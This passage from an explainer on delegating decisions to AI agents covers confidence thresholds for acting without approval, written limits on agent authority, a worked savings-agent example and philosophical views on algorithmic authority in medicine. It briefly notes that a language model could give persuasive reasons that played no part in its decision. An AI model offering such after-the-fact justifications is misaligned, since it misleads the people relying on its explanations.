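Armesto and Kolb leave the level of *α* open, but Chow's reject rule is one way to set it. If each question takes $2 worth of Ruth's attention, and an unauthorised action would cost her *L* dollars, the agent's confidence that an action is authorised has to be above 1 − 2/*L* for it to act without asking.

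| Cost of an unauthorised action | Confidence needed to act without asking |
|---|---|
| $10 | 80% |
| $200 | 99% |
| $20,000 | 99.99% |

The last figure is almost impossible to check, because showing that the agent is wrong less than once in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 similar cases without an error. For the most serious actions, a sliding scale therefore becomes a ban on acting without approval.

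An agent can also do a lot of harm in small steps. If it is allowed to transfer $100 without asking, it could do so 200 times. Armesto and Kolb add rules for whole sequences of actions to prevent this. For example, a company might let someone draft a payment or approve it, but not both.

They also suggest measuring how often an agent takes unauthorised actions without asking, and how often it asks unnecessarily. Both measures matter, because an agent that asks about everything will never take an unauthorised action. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment, and both authors are executives at a software company that builds such systems. They acknowledge that a bad policy can authorise a harmful action.

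#### Whether to use an agent at all

A simpler program may do the job without any need for these rules. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want developers to write down why an agent is warranted before they build one. Their "Agency Justification Record" asks whether

- the steps are too unpredictable to plan in advance
- the task involves messy information, such as clinical notes
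- the agent has to act in several systems
- somebody can check its progress before harm occurs
- the developers can limit the harm
- the agent would beat a simpler method by an amount fixed in advance.

A task should meet most of these criteria. Some conditions rule out an agent regardless of the other criteria, for example if a fixed procedure already works well or if nobody can verify the results.

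They approve an agent that coordinates patients' discharge from hospital, on condition that it reduces delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 cases. They reject one for routine code review because a language model with a fixed prompt would be enough. Setting the margin beforehand prevents a team from calling any result a success, but 90 cases may be too few. If 10% of patients had a medication error before, a 20% reduction would mean about seven patients with errors instead of nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

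A second document, the "Agentic Delegation Policy", sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose and those it may never take. The hospital agent may read a patient's chart and draft instructions, but a clinician has to approve them, and the agent may never sign a discharge order. The policy also states when the agent must stop trying and hand the task back. If the developers change the model, they have to retest both its accuracy and these boundaries.

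Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners but have not yet tested either document on a real system. Their proposal also depends on developers recording information that most do not currently publish. They cite a survey of 30 deployed agents in which 25 had no published internal safety evaluations and 23 had no testing by outsiders.

Written limits on an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, don't show how independently it makes them in practice. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) distinguish this independence from authority and propose measuring it continuously. In their simulated supply chain, greater independence was only weakly related to costs. It helped companies far from the customer and harmed those close to the customer, which suggests that a single level of independence won't suit every task.

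### A worked example: Ruth's savings

Suppose Ruth has $50,000 and wants to keep 60% of it in a share fund and 40% in a bond fund. An agent would manage the money for $100 a year. The figures below are invented, but Ruth could roughly estimate each one herself.

#### List the decisions

"Managing savings" covers at least five kinds of decision: investing new deposits, rebalancing, replacing a fund with a cheaper one, changing the 60/40 split, and sending money out of the account. Ruth should consider them separately, because rebalancing has a right answer once she has chosen a rule, while the split depends on how much risk she is willing to accept.

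#### Estimate the inputs

Her rule is to check the split at the end of each month and rebalance if it is more than five percentage points off. She makes the right decision in 70% of months; in the others, she forgets or loses her nerve after shares fall. A wrong decision leaves her $60 worse off on average than a right one. Delegating would save her $10 worth of effort a month, after subtracting the effort of reading the agent's report, and she values making the decision herself at $1.

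Under the comparative accuracy rule, the agent has to be right at least 55% of the time, ignoring its fee. If it is right 95% of the time, delegating gains her $24 a month before the fee, which comes to $188 a year after the fee.

This does not yet count the risk of a serious fault, such as a fraudster gaining control of the agent. If that could cost Ruth $20,000, delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of it happening is below 0.94% a year. She can't establish whether the chance is that low by watching one account.

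#### Set limits

Ruth can limit the size of the agent's worst mistakes instead of trying to prove that they are very rare. Suppose it can move at most $2,500 a month between the two funds, and she would notice a fault within two months. It could then put no more than $5,000 in the wrong fund, and a 20% fall in that fund would cost her $1,000. Delegating is now worthwhile as long as the chance of a serious fault is below 18.8% a year. At a pessimistic 5%, the expected loss is $50 a year and she still gains $138.

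| Decision | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Invest new deposits | Act and report, within the $2,500 monthly limit |
| Rebalance | Act and report, within the same limit |
| Replace a fund | Propose, then wait for her approval |
| Change the split | Explain the options |
| Send money out, borrow or open accounts | Nothing |

The bank or fund company has to enforce the limit and the ban in the last row, because if Ruth only tells the agent about them, a fault in the agent could also make it break them.

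#### Run a trial

A three-month trial would include only three rebalancing decisions. Ruth can get more evidence by giving the agent the month-end figures for the last five years and checking its 60 answers against her rule. If it gets 57 right, its estimated accuracy is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 86% to 99%. Even at 86% she would gain about $73 a year, so the agent still meets the threshold.

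This test works for rebalancing because the right answer doesn't depend on what happened next. It would be a poor test of choosing funds, since the model may have learned from its training data which funds did well. Ruth should also include a few cases where the provider's own fund is the worse choice.

She could then let the agent manage $5,000 for three months, approving every move herself. Three months is too short to measure its accuracy, but she would find out whether its reports are clear, whether the bank blocks a move above the limit, and how long it takes to cut off the agent's access.

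#### Decide when to review and withdraw

Ruth should judge the agent by whether it followed her rule. If she dismisses it whenever her savings fall, she will probably do so after a crash, when she most needs it to keep to the plan.

An agent that is right 95% of the time has about a 12% chance of making two or more mistakes in a year and a 2% chance of making three or more. If its accuracy fell to 70%, those chances would rise to about 92% and 75%. Two mistakes are therefore a good trigger for a review, which takes her an hour, and three for withdrawal. She should cut off the agent's access at once if it tries to do anything in the last row of the table.

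She should repeat the five-year test if the provider changes the model, and re-estimate her inputs if the fee rises. Changes in her own life matter too. If she decides to buy a house next year, an agent that correctly keeps 60% of her money in shares would be following an outdated plan.

#### Change one input

Suppose everything about the agent stays the same, but Ruth is better at rebalancing than she thought.

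| Ruth's own accuracy | Yearly gain from delegating |
|---|---|
| 70% | $138 |
| 80% | $66 |
| 90% | −$6 |

If her own accuracy is above about 89%, she should instead keep the decision and perhaps set a free monthly reminder to check the split. If she doesn't know how often she follows her rule, she can look at her old statements before spending more time testing the agent.

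## Justifying a threshold

Ruth can set whatever threshold she likes for her savings agent, since the money is hers. But a clinic that lets a program choose its patients' treatments must be able to justify its threshold to them. Patients have no reason to accept a threshold chosen for convenience, such as a round number or whatever accuracy the current software has reached.

Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 people for high blood pressure. Each can take a strong drug, which prevents more strokes but causes tiredness, or a mild one. Patients currently choose with a doctor, and when specialists review the choices a year later, they judge 70% of them right. The clinic could instead buy one of two programs.

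| Who chooses | 900 patients with healthy kidneys | 100 patients with kidney disease | Right choices in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and doctor | 70% | 70% | 700 |
| Program A | 95% | 60% | 915 |
| Program B | 91% | 91% | 910 |

The clinic could defend its decision by pointing to the results, by showing that the program helps each patient act on her own reasons, or by appealing to principles that every patient could accept. These defences do not all support the same program.

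### The best expected results

If we judge a threshold by its outcomes, the right one gives the best results on average, counting everyone affected. For this clinic, that threshold is 70% if we ignore effort and the value of choosing, because any program with higher accuracy would increase the number of right choices. Both programs pass, and the clinic should buy program A because it gives five more patients the right drug.

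Some legal scholars defend AI judges on similar grounds. Tasioulas's *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* discusses Eugene Volokh, who would accept an AI judge if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as a human judge's did, however it reached its decisions. Sunstein adds that algorithms avoid "noise", meaning unwanted variation between decisions. In the American asylum system, which assigned cases to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Two doctors at the clinic may also disagree about the same patient, whereas a program would always give her the same answer, though that answer might be wrong.

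An obvious objection is that this leaves out who decides. Tasioulas cites Plato's *Laws*, which describes two kinds of doctor. One treats enslaved people, hurrying from patient to patient and prescribing by trial and error without explaining anything. The other treats free citizens, learns about their illness from them, explains it to them, and prescribes nothing until they consent. Most patients would prefer the second doctor even if both cured equally many people.

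Someone who justifies the threshold by outcomes can reply that being asked is itself an outcome. If choosing with a doctor is worth as much to each patient as a ten-point rise in accuracy, the threshold rises from 70% to 80%. The value of choosing, *v*, raises the threshold in the same way in the break-even rule. Outcomes can also explain why people should usually run their own lives. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) point out in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* that a utilitarian such as Mill can argue that people generally know how to advance their own good, and that doing so is an important part of their well-being.

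This answers much of the objection, but Mill's point about what people know gets weaker as programs improve. And once the value of choosing is a number in a total, other people's gains can outweigh it. If the clinic could easily have let a patient choose, as she wanted, but made program A compulsory, it could hardly justify this to her by saying that nine other patients were glad of the program.

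A total also doesn't show who gets the mistakes. Compared with program B, program A makes 36 more right choices for patients with healthy kidneys and 31 fewer for those with kidney disease. It lowers the risk of a wrong choice from 9% to 5% for most patients but raises it from 9% to 40% for the rest. The clinic could count each right choice for a patient with kidney disease double, which would put program B ahead by 1,001 to 975. But it would need a reason for the extra weight that doesn't come from adding up results.

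### Serving the patient's own reasons

Joseph Raz, who wrote mainly about governments, wanted to explain how one person could have a duty to follow another's orders. According to his service conception of authority, authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) quotes a passage in which Raz compares following an authority to using a technical device. In both cases, people still use their own judgement to decide what to rely on.

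The core of the view is the normal justification thesis. Someone normally has authority over Ruth if treating that person's directives as binding would make her comply better with the reasons that already apply to her than trying to act on those reasons directly. Her reasons for preferring one drug to the other include avoiding a stroke and staying awake at work.

An opaque program can meet this condition, because a record can show that it does well even if nobody can explain how. But the record has to cover people like the person relying on the program. Program A meets the condition for patients with healthy kidneys but not for those with kidney disease, who would do better with a doctor. Program B meets it for everyone. Raz accepts that authority varies from person to person. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, describes Raz's example of a pharmacologist, who may have no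 reason to defer to the law about which drugs are safe but should still defer to it on other subjects.

#### Matters to decide for oneself

Raz's independence condition adds that, for the decision at hand, acting on the right reasons must matter more than deciding for oneself. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing by leaving the rule to the board. If deciding the rule herself were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might have no authority over her on it.

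Improving the program doesn't help it meet this condition, because the condition depends on the decision and what it means to the patient. Ruth can leave the timing of her tablets to a program. But choosing between the drugs is partly a choice between a safer life and a more alert one, so it may be hers to make even if the program is 99% accurate.

#### The reasons behind a directive

According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Opacity causes the most trouble for this requirement. Tasioulas mentions an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. A treatment program might similarly give the mild drug to patients who book early appointments, because many of them have demanding jobs. Only the job is a reason to avoid tiredness, so a retired patient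 who likes mornings could get the wrong drug.

The developers could reply that they trained the program to prevent strokes and tiredness, which are the patients' own concerns. That may satisfy a loose reading of the thesis, since Raz allows authorities to serve people's reasons indirectly. But on Kirby's reading, the authority itself must try to weigh those reasons, and a program that only finds correlations probably doesn't.

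According to the pre-emption thesis, Ruth should let a directive replace the reasons it was meant to take into account, and not add it to her own view of the drugs and weigh everything up again. Suppose a program is right 90% of the time, Ruth is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 choices between two drugs they disagree 26 times, and the program is right in 18 of those. If she overrules it in a random half of the disagreements, her accuracy drops from 90% to 85%. If the program is opaque, though, she may not know which reasons the directive replaces. If she can't tell whether the program considered her asthma, she won't know whether she should still consider it herself.

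#### Knowing that the authority is legitimate

Raz also requires that people be able to learn through reasonable inquiry that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they would follow the right one only by luck. The inquiry should be more thorough when more is at stake. Ruth wouldn't need to understand how the program works if she could look up an independent test of it on patients like her. If the maker keeps such tests secret, the program could have an excellent record and still have no authority over her.

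Kirby finds Raz unclear about whether a person must actually believe that an authority is legitimate to be bound by it. If so, a patient who distrusts a good program for silly reasons is not bound by it. If not, a program could bind a patient who has never accepted it, and it becomes harder for Raz to claim that she is still relying on her own judgement.

### Objections to Raz

Stephen Darwall objects that being right doesn't give anyone the standing to make demands. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, discuss his example of an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner may do better by treating the order as binding, but he isn't accountable to the clock if he goes back to sleep.

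Star and Delmas agree with Raz. They think a life coach whom the man hired to improve his discipline could have authority over him, and that ignoring the coach would be imprudent even if nobody could blame the man for it. They suggest that even the alarm clock might have authority. Darwall could reply that the coach has authority only because of the contract, since a well-informed stranger who gave the same orders would have none. Star and Delmas answer that the man lacks good grounds to trust the stranger, which explains the difference without appealing to the contract.

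The legal philosopher Kenneth Himma also rejects the normal justification thesis, both as a reason for an individual to accept someone's authority and as a test of whether a state is legitimate. One reason to reject it is that although a friend who knows more medicine than Ruth can give her excellent advice, that knowledge alone doesn't seem to give the friend a right to tell her what to do.

Ruth may be foolish to ignore a good program, but she doesn't wrong the program or its maker. Darwall and Himma therefore give her good reason to deny that she *ought* to delegate just because the program is better. The weaker claim, that she should be willing to delegate, still holds because it doesn't depend on anyone having a right to give her orders.

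Quigley's objection is more practical. Suppose one of the drugs once gave Ruth a rash that never got into her records. She is no expert on drugs, but on this point she is more reliable than the program. Quigley calls this accidental expertise. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, so Ruth has to think about the merits of a choice to find out whether the program has authority over it. The pre-emption thesis was supposed to make this deliberation unnecessary.

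Quigley would replace pre-emption with a habit of obedience, in which a person obeys automatically unless something prompts them to stop and think. Ruth would follow the program unless she noticed a warning sign, such as a drug she had reacted to before. She was right in eight of the 26 disagreements in the example. If warning signs let her pick out four of those eight without any false alarms, her accuracy would rise from 90% to 94%. Quigley's model seems better than strict pre-emption for anyone using a program that lacks some of the facts.

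Placani doubts that people can know that Raz's conditions are met. She argues that meeting them shows only that Ruth would do well to act *as if* the program were legitimate, not that it is. That is a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether she has a duty to obey, but a patient choosing a drug may need only a good reason to act.

Her complaint that Raz never fully explains "right reason" is a bigger problem for the clinic. The specialists who judged 70% of the choices right had to decide how much tiredness a lower risk of a stroke was worth. A patient who weighs the two differently has no reason to accept the 70% figure or the figures for the programs.

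Placani also stresses Raz's concession that the value of conforming to reason and the value of deciding for oneself may be too different to compare. In that case, nothing settles whether a person is subject to the authority. The break-even rule assumes that Ruth can put a number on *v*. If Raz is right, some decisions have no such number and therefore no break-even accuracy.

### Power and procedure

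A program can serve each patient well and still give its makers a great deal of power. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that good ends alone don't justify using AI to exercise power over others. The people who hold the power must also use it in the right way and have the authority to use it. Otherwise, he thinks, they threaten individual freedom, social equality and people's ability to govern themselves together.

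Lazar's example is the smartphone software for tracing contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Google and Apple chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that public health authorities should have made that decision, even if the companies struck the right balance. Similarly, if one company's program chose drugs for millions of patients, a few of its employees would decide how much tiredness a whole country should accept to prevent a stroke. Raising the accuracy threshold would not take that decision away from them, and might make the problem worse if only one company could reach the new level. The clinic could reduce the problem by asking each patient how she weighs tiredness against the risk of a stroke and entering her answer into the program.

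On procedure, Lazar wants people subject to such power to be able to understand a decision and contest it. He suggests that very complex systems may be unable to meet these standards. Tasioulas examines the same worry in his case against replacing judges. He says an AI's decision may have no explanation, or one that only technicians understand. An explanation might also describe correlations without justifying the decision, or offer a justification that played no part in producing it. A language model could easily write a persuasive paragraph about Ruth's drug using reasons that played no part in its decision.

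Tasioulas also wants someone to answer for each decision. The people who install an AI judge are responsible for installing it, but he thinks this differs from answering for a decision about a particular person. He adds that a judge and a litigant can recognise each other as people who guide their conduct by reasons, and a machine can't take part in that. He quotes a psychologist who found that offenders preferred a human judge even when they knew the human might make more mistakes.

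These arguments apply only partly to Ruth. A court's decision would bind her, but she can refuse a drug. If she asks a program to choose one, her doctor can still explain what the drug does. The arguments apply much more strongly if the clinic won't treat her unless she accepts the program's choice. Tasioulas himself accepts that better results may sometimes outweigh the loss in procedure, and he would judge each use of AI separately.

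### What each patient could accept

Rubel and colleagues propose a test of reasonable endorsement, under which an action is permissible only if it fits principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse. A person might endorse a principle because it agrees with her own values, or because it sets fair terms of cooperation that she would accept if others did too. The test draws on Kant's rule against treating people merely as means and on Scanlon's view that people should be able to justify their conduct to one another.

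Their main example is IMPACT, a system for rating schoolteachers in Washington, DC. The city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and 5% in 2011. Much of a teacher's score came from an estimate of how much she had raised her pupils' test scores. But the American Statistical Association reports that teachers account for about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores. The table shows how the four factors that Rubel and colleagues weigh apply to these teachers and to the clinic's patients.

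| Factor | Teachers under IMPACT | Patients at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | One teacher's lessons were good enough to film as a model, but her overall rating was average | Both programs are right more often than patients and doctors |
| Responsibility | Pupils' poverty could lower a teacher's score | A program might withhold a drug from someone who missed appointments because she had no transport |
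| Stakes | A teacher could lose her job | A patient could have a stroke or be tired for years |
| Relative burden | The system probably hurt teachers in poor areas most | Program A is wrong for 40% of kidney patients but only 5% of the others |

Whether people are responsible for the things a program's decision depends on matters mainly when the program rations or penalises, so this factor needs care in medicine. Teachers could object to losing their jobs over things they couldn't control, but treatment should depend on kidney disease, even though patients can't control that either.

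Whether a program is acceptable to use can depend on the stakes, even when its accuracy stays the same. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, was right in about 68% of cases, according to researchers associated with its maker. Rubel and colleagues think offenders could more plausibly endorse using it to decide what support they need than to decide their sentences. Patients might likewise endorse using a program to suggest a drug more readily than using it to choose one.

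Relative burden counts against a system when the burden is arbitrary, reflects an unjustifiable distinction, or adds to a group's existing disadvantage. Kidney patients could reasonably object to program A because program B would spare them many mistakes and leave everyone else only slightly worse off.

Raz's view also rules out program A for kidney patients, but only because they would do better with a doctor. If program A were right for 75% of them, it would pass the normal justification thesis, since a doctor is right for 70%. They could still reasonably refuse to endorse it, because program B would be right for 91% of them. Raz asks only whether a person does better by following an authority than by managing without it, but whether she can reasonably refuse also depends on how her burden compares with other people's.

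A patient might also endorse a rule that serves her badly. Suppose the strong drug is scarce and the clinic gives it to those at the highest risk. Ruth, whose risk is moderate, might do better by asking a doctor she knows for a favour, but she could still accept the rule as fair. Raz can reach the same result by counting fairness among the reasons that already apply to her, so here the two views differ mainly in their explanations.

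Reasonable endorsement is better at ruling thresholds out than at picking one. Rubel and colleagues assign no weights to the four factors, and they say that what it is reasonable to ask of people varies too much between fields for a general account. Patients could probably endorse a threshold of either 80% or 85%. Having excluded any threshold that some patients had good reason to refuse, the clinic could then choose between these two by their expected results.

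### Why a sharp line is defensible

If the clinic sets its threshold at 82%, it will accept a program that is right 82.1% of the time and reject one that is right 81.9% of the time, although no patient could notice the difference. Reliability, stakes and the importance of choosing all vary by degree, so none of them changes suddenly at 82%.

The clinic still has to decide whether to use a program, but setting the threshold slightly wrong does little harm, because near the break-even accuracy using a program is about as good as not using it. Suppose the true break-even accuracy is 82%, a right choice is worth $100 more than a wrong one, and the programs on the market are spread evenly between 70% and 100% accuracy. If the clinic mistakenly sets the threshold at 84%, it rejects one program in 15 that it should have used, and loses an average of $1 per choice on each. Averaged over all the programs,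 the mistake costs about 7 cents per choice. A threshold of 88% would cost 60 cents. That error is three times as large but costs nine times as much, because the clinic rejects three times as many good programs and loses three times as much on each, on average.

A fixed threshold also saves people from arguing about every case. Star and Delmas give the example of a speed limit, which drivers do better to treat as binding than to recalculate for themselves. Developers can plan around a published threshold, and the clinic can't quietly lower it for a supplier it likes.

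Fixed lines work worst for people with strong reasons to be on the other side. Quigley imagines a government that sensibly restricts travel between districts during a pandemic. Someone living beside a boundary has a sick relative a few streets away in the next district who isn't getting proper care. The government had to draw the boundary somewhere, but its reasons for drawing it there have little to do with whether this person should go and help. Similarly, the clinic can keep a sharp line for programs but make exceptions for patients, such as someone who has reacted badly to the drug a program picked. It can also let a program that narrowly misses the line suggest drugs without choosing them.

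### Who has to prove what

The clinic's present arrangement gives the wrong drug to 300 of every 1,000 patients, and nobody had to prove that this was good enough. Yet people often assume that whoever wants to introduce an algorithm must prove that it is good enough.

Tasioulas considers the complaint that he compares AI with ideal judges instead of real ones. Real judges may not know why they decided as they did, and may come up with their reasons afterwards. He replies that human judges are at least capable of living up to the ideal, so people can reasonably hope that they will. That hope has some value, but probably little to a patient whose doctor explains nothing and prescribes the wrong drug.

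A high standard of proof can also do harm. Suppose the clinic thinks there is an 80% chance that a program would give 100 more patients a year the right drug, and a 20% chance that it would give 100 fewer. On average, 60 more patients a year would get the right drug, but a clinic that insists on being 95% sure would not use the program. If the clinic held a one-year trial that settled the question before anyone relied on the program, it would lose that average gain of 60 for the year. Afterwards the average gain would be 80 a year, because the clinic would drop a bad program. That is 20 more than without the trial, so the clinic would need three more years to make up the loss. If it could learn as much by using the program and watching the results, it should start at once.

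There are still reasons to ask more of a program than of a doctor. As with biased software in the courts, one faulty program can harm patients at every clinic that uses it. The people who run a program also usually hold the evidence. Rubel and colleagues report that Houston's schools, which rated teachers with a system similar to Washington's, refused to correct a score even when a teacher proved it was wrong, because they would have had to redo the analysis and change other teachers' scores.

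Those who want to decide for someone else and can produce the evidence should therefore bear most of the burden of proof. The clinic should tell patients how well the program does for people like them, and how well its own doctors do. Ruth also needs evidence when she delegates a choice that affects only herself, but she doesn't have to show it to anyone.

### People who value choosing differently

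In the lottery experiments, some people paid to choose and others paid not to. Suppose the clinic's patients also differ, and that half value choosing their drug at $5 and half at $25, after subtracting the effort of choosing. If a right choice is again worth $100 more than a wrong one, and patients choosing with a doctor are right 70% of the time, the algorithm's break-even accuracy is 75% for the first group and 95% for the second.

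A program that is right 88% of the time would leave each patient in the first group $13 better off and each patient in the second $7 worse off. If the clinic set one threshold at the average, 85%, everyone would get the program, for an average gain of $3. If it let each patient decide whether to use the program, the average gain would be $6.50. The other justifications also support letting each patient decide. Raz's independence condition can hold for one patient and fail for another, and patients who care about choosing could reasonably object to losing the choice if letting them keep it would burden others little.

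Letting a patient opt out of the program sometimes costs others more. If each opt-out takes up $5 worth of a doctor's time, it is still worthwhile for a patient when the program would cost her $7. At $10, it isn't worthwhile by this calculation. Reasonable endorsement would also require the clinic to consider who bears the $10. A patient who simply likes choosing may have to accept the program if the money comes out of the care of sicker patients, but probably not if it adds a few cents to everyone's bill.

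Conversely, patients who dislike choosing may accept a program that isn't good enough. A patient whose break-even accuracy is 60% might be content with a program that is right 65% of the time, but the clinic shouldn't offer it to her if a doctor could make better choices for her. The clinic can set a minimum standard for any program it offers and let patients apply stricter thresholds of their own.

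Everyone on a public road faces the same driverless cars, so they need a shared threshold that each of them could accept, whether they love driving, hate it or ride a bicycle. On Lazar's view, the people who set it should get their authority from those who use the road, and a company that makes the cars doesn't get its authority from them.
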